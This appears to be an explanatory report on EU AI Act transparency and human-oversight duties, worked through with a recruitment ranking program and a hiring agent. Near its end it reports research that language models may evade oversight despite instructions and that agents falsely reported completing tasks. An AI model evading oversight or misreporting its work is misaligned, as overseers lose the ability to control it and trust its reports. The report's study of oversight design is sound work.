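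The ranking program is such a back-end system, so Article 50 doesn't entitle the applicant to know that it ranked her 212th, even though she must be told that a chatbot giving her the closing date is an AI. Article 50 mainly targets deception and impersonation, and she can't mistake the ranking program for a person because she never interacts with it.

Notice is also unnecessary if an AI tool drafts an email and a recruiter properly reviews and sends it, because the applicant is then corresponding with the recruiter. The European Commission adds that a provider can't avoid the duty merely because a human could step in. A chatbot that answers applicants on its own must identify itself as AI even if a recruiter can read along.

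AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, have to disclose more. According to the guidelines, an agent that approaches candidates must reveal that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider doesn't know in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the provider should design it to identify itself wherever interaction is reasonably likely.

The notice must be clear and easy to distinguish from other information. A sentence in the terms of use or a notice several menus deep does not meet this requirement. A notice also does not make an illegal system legal. Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people about emotion recognition, but Article 5 prohibits its use in the workplace.

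### Marking and labelling generated content

The provider of a generative system must mark its output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Article 50(2) requires the marking method to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The deployer must add a disclosure that people can perceive, but only to deepfakes and to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

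If the vendor adds a feature that writes rejection letters, the vendor must mark the generated text, unless the feature only helps with standard editing. The employer doesn't have to label the letters, because they inform one applicant rather than the public.

Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That deadline has passed, so these older systems must now mark their output too. The extension covered only marking. For example, a 2025 chatbot that also generates images had to identify itself as AI from 2 August but had until 2 December to start marking its images.

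Providers don't have to go back and mark content generated before 2 August 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the labelling duty depends on the date of publication, so an article that a newspaper generated in July and published in September needs a label unless the editorial exception applies. The European Commission also considers that the exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so an old recruitment chatbot must be identified to users as AI even if the high-risk rules never apply to it.

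The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In a communication of 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) approved their content but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

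A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models, gives more practical detail on marking and labelling. It was published on 10 June 2026, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026). The European Commission reports that both it and the AI Board have assessed the code as adequate. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), says that providers generally commit to several layers of machine-readable marking, while deployers commit to labelling. The code includes icons that deployers may use as labels, according to FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation.

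MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* reports that nearly 200 organisations have signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it. Other companies can comply in their own way, but the Commission expects them to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the code. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information. The code doesn't cover the notice that a chatbot must give under Article 50(1).

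A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, even if the breach did not affect them.

### Notices to workers and applicants

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, to inform those people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system. A ranking that recruiters use to choose whom to interview clearly assists in such decisions, so the employer must inform applicants.

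The provision doesn't require the notice to state the product's name, the vendor, the applicant's rank or her right to an explanation. It sets no time for the notice, unlike Article 26(7), which requires employers to inform workers before using a system. An employer could try to argue that a line in the rejection letter is enough. A notice in the job advertisement would be much more useful, because the applicant could still explain her foreign degree in her application.

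Under Article 26(7), an employer that also uses the program to rank its own staff for promotion must first inform the affected workers and their representatives, following any national rules on consultation. An outside applicant isn't yet a worker there, so she depends on Article 26(11), while an employee who applies for another post internally can probably rely on both. The recruiters who operate the program aren't obviously "subject" to it, unless it also records how quickly they work or how often they disagree with the ranking.

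The European Commission treats these notices as complementary to those under Article 50 and allows deployers to combine them. An employer with a recruitment chatbot could therefore also disclose the ranking program in the chatbot's opening message.

### Explanations of individual decisions

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in reaching a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a job opportunity, possibly through discrimination, should qualify.

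The explanation comes from the employer, which didn't build the program. The employer can easily describe its own procedure: the program ranked 400 applications, recruiters read the top 20, and the applicant's was 212th. It may not know why she ranked 212th, and to explain that it depends on what the vendor's instructions and interface show about individual scores. An honest answer might be that the program gave little weight to her degree, while "other candidates were a better match" would hardly be meaningful.

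It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the part that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. The grace period for older systems under Article 111(2) is another obstacle. An applicant who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 would probably lose.

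Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision made solely by automated means. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An applicant whose file nobody opened because of its rank could similarly argue that the ranking was itself a decision. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that providing a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation.

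Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. It therefore adds most when a recruiter read the application but relied on the AI system's ranking, because the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not cover that case.

### The public database

Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database that Article 71 requires the Commission to set up. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The public must be able to search the database easily, and it should be machine-readable.

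The public cannot see entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a section open only to the Commission and certain authorities. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally. These exceptions cover several of the uses that people have most reason to worry about.

Providers that consider an Annex III system not to be high-risk under Article 6(3) must also register it. The Digital Omnibus kept this duty but reduced the information they must submit, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. Providers must still summarise their grounds in the database, so a trade union or a competitor can spot a doubtful exemption and complain.

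The database contains more about public deployers than private ones. A city council that uses the ranking program must register that use, along with summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and, where applicable, its data protection assessment. A private employer does not have to register its use, so the public can find out that the program exists and how it works, but not which companies use it.

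The starting date for registration is unclear, as it is for Article 86. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 49 and 71, but without the classification rules, it is hard to say which systems providers must register. In practice, providers will probably start registering recruitment software in December 2027, when the other high-risk duties start.

### What model developers publish

Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the data used to train them. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. It also covers free and open-source models, although most of these are exempt from the duty to write documentation for authorities and downstream companies.

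The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers must list the main datasets and the largest internet domains from which they collected text or other content. For most providers, the largest domains are the top 10% by amount of content. A newspaper can find out whether a provider relied heavily on its website, but an author can't check whether a particular article was used.

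According to FEDIL, the AI Office has full powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate models, and breaches of the duties carry the same maximum fines as breaches of Article 50. In 2026 the Commission approached more than 30 companies about the training-data summary. So many approaches suggest that publishing the summary had not become routine, although an approach is not a finding that a company broke the law.

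Evidence from before these enforcement powers began also shows that developers say little about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 indicators, which cover how they build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025), reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

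The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies changed. The 2025 edition added new indicators, including some on data acquisition and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company could publish the same information as the year before and get a lower score. The range within 2025 is better evidence because every company faced the same indicators. IBM's 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers, so companies that disclose far less are largely choosing to.

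Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The EU summary should improve disclosure about training data but will do little to reveal what happens after release, which matters most to the people affected, such as applicants ranked by a program built on one of these models. The index also measures only how much developers disclose, not whether the information is accurate or whether anyone reads it.

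### Notices under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST framework defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. Although this definition seems broader than Article 50, the framework lets each organisation decide what to tell people and when, and it gives people no claim against anyone if they are told nothing.

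MEASURE 3.3 goes beyond the AI Act in one respect, by calling for processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. Article 86 entitles an applicant to an explanation and Article 85 lets her complain to an authority, but neither obliges the employer to reconsider her application. An employer that seriously followed MEASURE 3.3 would give her a way to appeal the decision.

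Content provenance is a main topic of NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), the July 2024 supplement. Provenance means information about where content came from and how it was changed. The profile discusses watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content, and metadata, which accompanies it. Article 50(2) has much the same aim, and a provider could use the same tools for both, but under the profile each organisation chooses whether and how far to apply them.

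Under control A.8.5 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation determines and documents its obligations to report information about its AI system to interested parties. The obligations come from elsewhere. An employer in the EU would list the notice required by Article 26(11) of the AI Act, while an employer in a country without such a law could have a very short list and still satisfy an auditor. Control A.8.3 adds a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts. A job applicant could use it to complain, but the control doesn't entitle her to an explanation.

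### What the rejected applicant can find out

Suppose the vendor first sells its program in January 2028, so the high-risk rules cover it. The Brazilian engineer applies that spring, the program ranks her 212th, and she receives a rejection letter.

| Duty | What she can learn | What she cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 50(1) | That the employer's chatbot is an AI system, if it has one | That a different program ranked her |
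| Art. 50(2) | That AI generated the letter, if she has a tool that detects the mark | Whether AI influenced the decision |
| Art. 50(3) and (4) | Nothing, since the program doesn't read emotions and the letter isn't a public text | Anything about the ranking |
| Art. 26(7) | Nothing directly, since she isn't an employee | What the employer told its workforce |
| Art. 26(11) | That she was subject to a high-risk AI system | The product's name, her rank or the reasons, unless the employer volunteers them |
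| Art. 86 | The program's part in the decision and the decision's main elements | How the program treated other applicants |
| Arts. 49 and 71 | The program's purpose, basic logic and instructions for use | Which private employers use it |
| Art. 53(1)(d) | The broad data sources of the underlying language model, if there is one | Which past applications the vendor used to train the ranking |

The most valuable information for her is in the vendor's instructions in the database. They say that the program finds only about 59% of suitable applicants with non-EU qualifications, and that recruiters should read all these applicants' applications in full. If the employer's explanation shows that nobody read hers, she has good evidence that the employer ignored the instructions, which Article 26(1) requires it to follow.

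She needs the system's name to find those instructions, and no provision clearly obliges the employer to give it to her. Article 86 entitles her to know the system's role, but an employer could describe that without naming the system. A careful employer would include the name and a link to the database entry in its first notice, but one that fears complaints has a reason to leave them out.

Even with the name, the applicant sees only her own case and the vendor's test results. Discrimination usually becomes visible when someone compares many applicants, but none of these duties gives her the figures for this employer, so she doesn't know that its logs contain forty similar cases. A market surveillance authority could look for them after a complaint under Article 85, and an equality body could request documentation through that authority. Her best option may therefore be to report what she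 has learned to one of them.

If the vendor had first sold the same program in March 2027 and left the design unchanged, she would probably not have any of the information in the last table that depends on the high-risk rules. The private employer would not have to notify her under Article 26(11), and the database might contain no entry. She could still use her rights under the GDPR, but she would first have to suspect that a program had ranked her.

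## What human oversight requires

Notices and explanations usually reach a job applicant too late to prevent a bad ranking, so preventing one depends on people at the employer who can recognise the mistake and act on it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make this oversight possible, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign suitable people to it. Both articles apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027.

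### What the provider must build or prescribe

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A ranking program that shows recruiters a sorted list of names but not the applications would not meet this requirement, even if the recruiters were very good at their jobs.

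Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14(2) refers in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight by recruiters is therefore no substitute for improvements the vendor could have made to its program. Melanie Fink, who wrote a commentary on Article 14, similarly cautions that an overseer shouldn't be the only safeguard against disaster (Leiden University, 2026).

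The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants could hide an applicant's rank until the recruiter has read the application, or it could instruct the employer to have recruiters read certain applications in full.

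Writing instructions costs the vendor much less than building oversight into the program. The vendor can write that "a qualified recruiter must check every result" and leave the employer to provide the staff time. The Act limits this a little, because a measure left to the deployer must be "appropriate" for the deployer to implement. An instruction to read all 400 applications in full is hardly appropriate if the vendor sells the program as a way to avoid that reading.

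### The five abilities of an overseer

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | Example in the ranking program |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies | Know that the program underrates non-EU qualifications, and notice if it suddenly ranks every applicant from one university last |
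| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Know that a high rank can make a mediocre application look better |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a probability or only determines the order of the list |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Move an applicant from 212th place to the interview list |
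| (e) Intervene in the operation or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the program without losing applications or sending half of the rejection letters |

Point (b) is weaker than the others, because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still follow the ranking. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the Act should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes in the deployer's working environment. A recruiter's workload is one example.

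AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, suggests a more practical measure in a non-binding guide. The provider would include a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong output to test whether users notice. For example, the vendor could place a clearly excellent application near the bottom of a practice list and count how many recruiters select it anyway. This measures how recruiters behave, whereas a training slide on automation bias is evidence only that they were warned.

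The five abilities also leave out motivation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Points (a) and (c) concern information, while (d) and (e) concern power and self-control. None of the five points covers the intentions of a recruiter who understands the program perfectly but earns a bonus for filling vacancies quickly.

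### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a spectator to a list of banned fans, two such people must confirm the match before the stadium turns the spectator away.

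The value of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm 1%. If the same blurred photographs mislead them both, the rate could stay close to 10%. Recital 73 allows the system's operator to be one of the two checkers and says that automatic records of both checks in the logs could be enough.

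The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the areas where a false match can do the most damage. The rest of Article 14 still applies there. Under a separate rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who run biometric identification on recorded material may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

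The ranking program needs no second checker under the Act, although an employer may decide to use one.

### The people the deployer assigns

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The Act therefore does not set a number of overseers or a minimum time per decision.

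Professional experience doesn't settle the question of competence. Johannes Walter, a researcher whom Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, interviewed, gave the example of judges, who have a lot of legal training but not necessarily any in assessing advice from an AI system. The same goes for a recruiter with 20 years' experience of reading CVs. AESIA's guide recommends an assessment after training, to check that people have absorbed it. (AESIA addresses this advice to everyone who works with the system, not only overseers.)

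A person can have formal authority to override a program but find it hard to use in practice. For example, a recruiter might be able to accept the program's ranking with one click but need a manager's written permission to change it. She can technically override the program, but the employer has made agreeing much easier than disagreeing. Support includes having enough time and someone to ask when the output looks odd.

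To document oversight, an employer would do better to keep a list of named overseers, their training results, their written powers to override and stop the program, and the hours it gives them for the work than to rely on an organisational chart, which only shows who reports to whom. Companies often assume that the chart is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

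Article 4 contains a broader but weaker duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

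The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy. The amended article, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reprints in full on its *AI literacy* page, states that organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The regulator adds that they need no standardised courses, certificates or AI officer. But it recommends keeping records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

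The weaker wording of Article 4 doesn't lower the standard for overseers. Cabral (2025) explains that an overseer must have specialised knowledge of the particular system, while AI literacy is more general. A one-hour introduction to AI may be enough for an employee who occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot, but it won't teach a recruiter when to distrust the ranking program.

### Human review, the GDPR and management supervision

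Human oversight differs from human approval of every decision, though the two are easy to confuse. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is a "gate", and their approval is part of the decision process. If the system carries on by default but the person can step in, they are a "switch". In their view, oversight in the legal sense requires a switch who is also prepared for the task and able to reduce the risks substantially.

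Under this definition, a recruiter can oversee the program by monitoring it and stepping in when necessary, without approving each result. A recruiter who has to click "approve" on every ranking isn't necessarily overseeing the program. Baum and Laux accept that the same person can do both, but warn that someone who helps run a process may lack the distance to judge it.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit all of Article 14. The two-person check is a gate by their own definition, since nobody may act on a match until both people have confirmed it, yet the Act still lists it among the oversight measures. It is safer to say that Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, although such approval can be one way of meeting it.

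Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

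A hiring system can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, or the reverse. Suppose the program automatically rejects every applicant ranked below 80th, while a well-trained employee watches for anomalies and can stop it. This may be good oversight under Article 14, but the rejections are still solely automated, so the employer needs one of the GDPR exceptions. Now suppose a recruiter reads every application and makes each decision herself, but the vendor has given her no way to detect a malfunction or stop the program. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, but the vendor has breached Article 14.

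Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 requires only that a human be present, so a perfunctory click could satisfy it. That is a fair criticism of the text but a less fair one of how it is applied, because guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 already require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under those guidelines, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve a ranking without reading it.

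Management supervision differs from both. A head of recruitment who checks that her team fills vacancies on time is supervising people, and a board that approves an AI policy is governing the company. Neither would notice that the program had started to underrate engineers from Brazil unless someone gave them the relevant figures, and they would also need the power to respond.

A person can still oversee an AI system without analysing each decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer checks whether the decisions as a whole stay within a defined level of parity. A similar check on the ranking program would help the engineer only if someone ran it before the employer filled the post.

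### What NIST and ISO ask for

Several of the NIST framework's desired outcomes cover oversight. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that define and differentiate people's roles in oversight and in "human-AI configurations", which range from fully manual to fully autonomous. MAP 3.4 calls for processes to define, assess and document the proficiency of those who operate and work with the system. MAP 3.5 does the same for the oversight process.

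The voluntary NIST framework is more demanding than the binding EU AI Act on operator proficiency. Under MAP 3.4, an organisation should assess whether its operators are proficient, while Article 4 of the Act expressly requires no particular level of literacy. Article 26(2) closes this gap for the overseers of high-risk systems, but not for employees who use other AI tools.

NIST is also clearer than the Act about who may switch a system off. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation has mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and the responsibilities for doing so are "assigned and understood". The Act requires a means of stopping the system and an overseer with authority, and Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents certain risks. But these provisions do not expressly require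 a written decision on who gives the order.

This matters when the program serves more than one recruiter. Suppose a recruiter notices that the program ranks all graduates of one university last. She can stop it for her own vacancy, but it is also ranking applicants for 30 others. Only an IT administrator can shut it down completely, and he needs approval from the head of recruitment, who is on a plane. An employer that had followed MANAGE 2.4 would have decided in advance who may act when the head of recruitment is unavailable.

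Under the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on the use of AI (A.9), the organisation defines and documents processes for responsible use (A.9.2), identifies objectives to guide that use (A.9.3), and ensures that it uses the system as intended and according to the accompanying documentation (A.9.4). The controls don't specify what an overseer must be able to do. The guidance in Annex B is more detailed and suggests human reviewers with authority to override the system, monitoring of its accuracy, and ways to report concerns about its output. It also suggests considering whether automated decisions are appropriate at all.

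ISO and IEC also began a project, ISO/IEC 42105, on guidance for human oversight of AI systems. Guidance documents contain recommendations, so an organisation can't fail a certification audit under ISO/IEC 42001 just for not following them.

| Question | AI Act | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker design for oversight? | Yes, for high-risk systems | A desired outcome, with no fixed division between maker and user | The organisation sets its own objectives |
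| Who oversees? | People with competence, training, authority and support | People in roles that the organisation defines | People whom the organisation considers competent |
| Is a means of stopping the system necessary? | Yes, as appropriate and proportionate | Yes, with assigned responsibilities | Guidance suggests power to override decisions |
| Do some uses need two checkers? | Yes, for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | No | No |
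| What if oversight is missing? | An authority can act against the provider or deployer | No consequence under the framework | An auditor can object if the organisation's own processes required it |

Only the EU AI Act requires vendors to build products that a customer's staff can oversee. An employer that relies on the NIST and ISO frameworks would have to write this requirement into the purchase contract.

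### Oversight that works or oversight that is possible

It is disputed whether Article 14 requires oversight that actually catches errors or only a system that gives people the chance to catch them.

The case for the narrower duty rests on the words "can be effectively overseen" in Article 14(1) and "enabled" in Article 14(4), which both describe a capability. Article 14 is also a design requirement for the provider, who can't make another company's recruiters pay attention. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, takes this view, saying the article requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. AESIA's guide, however, says a human must be involved at some point in the process.

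Those who argue that oversight must work in practice can cite the words "effectively" and "during the period in which they are in use" in Article 14(1). They can also cite Article 14(2), which requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks, because an override button that nobody uses doesn't do that. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, not just provision for it at the design stage. Those who read Article 14 this way would expect records of who received an alert, what that person decided and why.

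Suppose the vendor plants 20 badly misplaced applications in a realistic trial of its program, and trained recruiters find three, even though every button works and the instructions are clear. If Article 14 only requires that oversight be possible, the vendor can reasonably argue that it complies and may sell the program. But if oversight has to work, the vendor must change the design first.

The better reading is probably closer to working oversight, because a capability that trained people fail to exercise under normal conditions is hard to call effective. But the words "can be" should still limit the vendor's duty. A vendor shouldn't be in breach because one recruiter was careless once, or because an employer gave its recruiters no training. It should have to show that suitable people can catch the errors that matter under the working conditions the vendor can expect. Whether a particular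 employer provides such people and conditions is then a question for Article 26.

The Act still doesn't say how many errors overseers must catch. Three out of 20 seems too few, but it is unclear from the Act whether 12 would be enough. Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to show whether anyone presses a stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

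A harmonised standard could narrow the range. The relevant one, prEN 18229-1, covers logs, transparency and human oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a working draft in early 2026 and hadn't gone out for public comment.

### A recruiter who confirms 200 rankings an hour

Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to confirm the program's result for every applicant before it sends any rejection. If she confirms 200 an hour, she has 18 seconds for each applicant and finishes a vacancy with 400 applications in two hours.

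In Baum and Laux's terms, the recruiter is a gate but hardly an overseer. In 18 seconds she could glance at a name, a rank and perhaps a job title, but she couldn't assess an unfamiliar foreign degree. If the vacancy resembles those in the vendor's tests, about 40 of the 400 applicants are suitable, and the program has placed about seven of them outside the top fifth, where they all stay if she confirms everything.

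A low override rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless, since most of the program's results may be right. But if she overrides nothing across dozens of vacancies, the employer should be suspicious, because the vendor has stated that the program makes mistakes.

The employer is in the weaker legal position. It must follow the instructions, which require recruiters to read every application with a non-EU qualification in full. If 60 of the 400 applicants have such a qualification and each application takes five minutes, those applications take five hours. If she reviews the other 340 at her usual speed, the whole vacancy will take almost seven hours instead of two. An employer that allows only two hours hasn't given her the necessary support under Article 26(2), whatever authority her job description gives her. It may also find it hard to argue under the GDPR that the decisions weren't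 solely automated.

Oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the vendor can easily foresee a recruiter rushing through reviews. A button that confirms 50 results at once would count against the vendor. If the vendor advertises "200 reviews an hour" in its brochure, that speed may even be part of the program's intended purpose, since the Act takes sales material into account. The vendor could instead require the recruiter to open certain applications before rejecting them.

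More time may not fully solve the problem. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose idea of a dangerous patient has gradually come to match the output of the warning system she oversees. Similarly, a recruiter's idea of a good candidate might come to match a program's rankings after years of working with them. Baum and Laux suggest adding a structurally independent overseer and designing systems to reveal disagreements. The employer could have a colleague assess a sample of low-ranked applications each week without seeing the ranks.

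It would be unfair to blame only the recruiter if something goes wrong, because the recruiter didn't choose the 18 seconds. Nannini and colleagues cite Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures they couldn't realistically prevent.

### An agent that acts faster than anyone can approve

Now suppose the vendor replaces its ranking program with an AI agent that reads 400 applications, ranks them, invites ten people to interviews and rejects the rest, all within ten minutes. Nannini and colleagues include a nearly identical recruitment agent among their examples and classify it as high-risk.

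A recruiter can't approve each step at this speed, and making the agent wait for her would remove most of the benefit of using it. Article 14 doesn't generally require step-by-step approval. Nannini and colleagues argue that the words "appropriate and proportionate" make the form of oversight depend on the provider's risk assessment. Review after the event can be enough when an action's remaining risks are acceptable. But if an action is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable, the system needs a way for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt.

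They also propose that the software hold back only the action that needs a decision and any later actions that depend on it, while the agent continues with everything else. In the example, the hold has to come at the shortlist, before the agent sends any invitations. There are only ten interview slots, so if the agent filled them and held only the rejections for a day, a recruiter who found the engineer among the pending rejections would have no slot left to offer her.

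If a recruiter has to approve the shortlist, she is again a gate. If it takes effect after 24 hours unless she objects, she is a switch, and the employer has to make sure that she looks at it, because it becomes final even if she never reads it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people must also exercise oversight before the agent acts. The person in charge specifies rules, values and limits, and when the agent must hand over to a human. After the agent acts, they inspect what it did and revise the specification. The employer could require the agent to refer every application with a non-EU qualification to a recruiter and to stop if it is about to reject an unusually large share of them.

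The inspection should cover patterns as well as single actions. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each decision to decline a meeting may look reasonable, but together the refusals could cut a student off from supervision. The forty cases in the employer's logs form a similar pattern, which step-by-step approval could easily have missed.

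According to Baum and colleagues, this approach is compatible with Article 14. They match the features it needs to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4), leaving out awareness of automation bias. This gap matters because someone who has written careful rules may trust the agent more as a result. The words "in any particular situation" in point (d) also pose a difficulty, because rules set in advance shape all of the agent's decisions but don't let anyone reverse a particular one. An employer would still need a way to intervene before important decisions take effect, which the approach provides through its handover conditions.

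The limits must also hold when the agent doesn't follow instructions. Nannini and colleagues warn that a language model may have learned from its training to evade oversight, even where its instructions clearly forbid this, so they recommend constraints outside the model. If the software gives the agent no function for sending rejections, the agent can't send one through it, whatever its instructions are. They also cite tests in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. A recruiter should therefore inspect records from the email and calendar systems as well as the agent's account.

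Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a stop button to bring the system to a halt in a "safe state". If a recruiter stops a hiring agent after four minutes, it may already have rejected 150 people and double-booked two interviews. The vendor therefore has to decide in advance what happens to unfinished actions and show the recruiter which actions the agent has completed.

Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer will normally write the rules, while the provider must build an agent that can follow them and supply the means to inspect it. They leave open whether a deployer's rules could amount to a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider under Article 25. An employer that only adds limits within the vendor's settings has a good argument that it remains a deployer. It would be perverse to impose a provider's full duties on it for overseeing the agent more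 carefully.

Some agents may not be ready for use in recruitment. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their conditions and conclude that organisations should defer high-risk uses until they do. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in ways the provider can't trace. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules, so the legal obstacle for new recruitment agents now begins in December 2027. The Act has no exemption for systems that are too fast to oversee. A vendor that can't find a workable way for people to oversee its agent will have to slow the agent down, restrict what it can do or keep it off the market.

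## Whether human overseers catch errors

The oversight duty in Article 14 rests on the premise that a person who can see an AI system's output, understand it and override it will reduce the harm the system causes. This holds only if overseers notice wrong output, if explanations help them judge it, and if their overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have tested all three conditions, in some cases on recruiters. The results are mixed, but on the whole they suggest that an employer cannot count on a single reviewer to protect applicants.

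### Recruiters who oversee a biased program

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, describes the experiment closest to the ranking program. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

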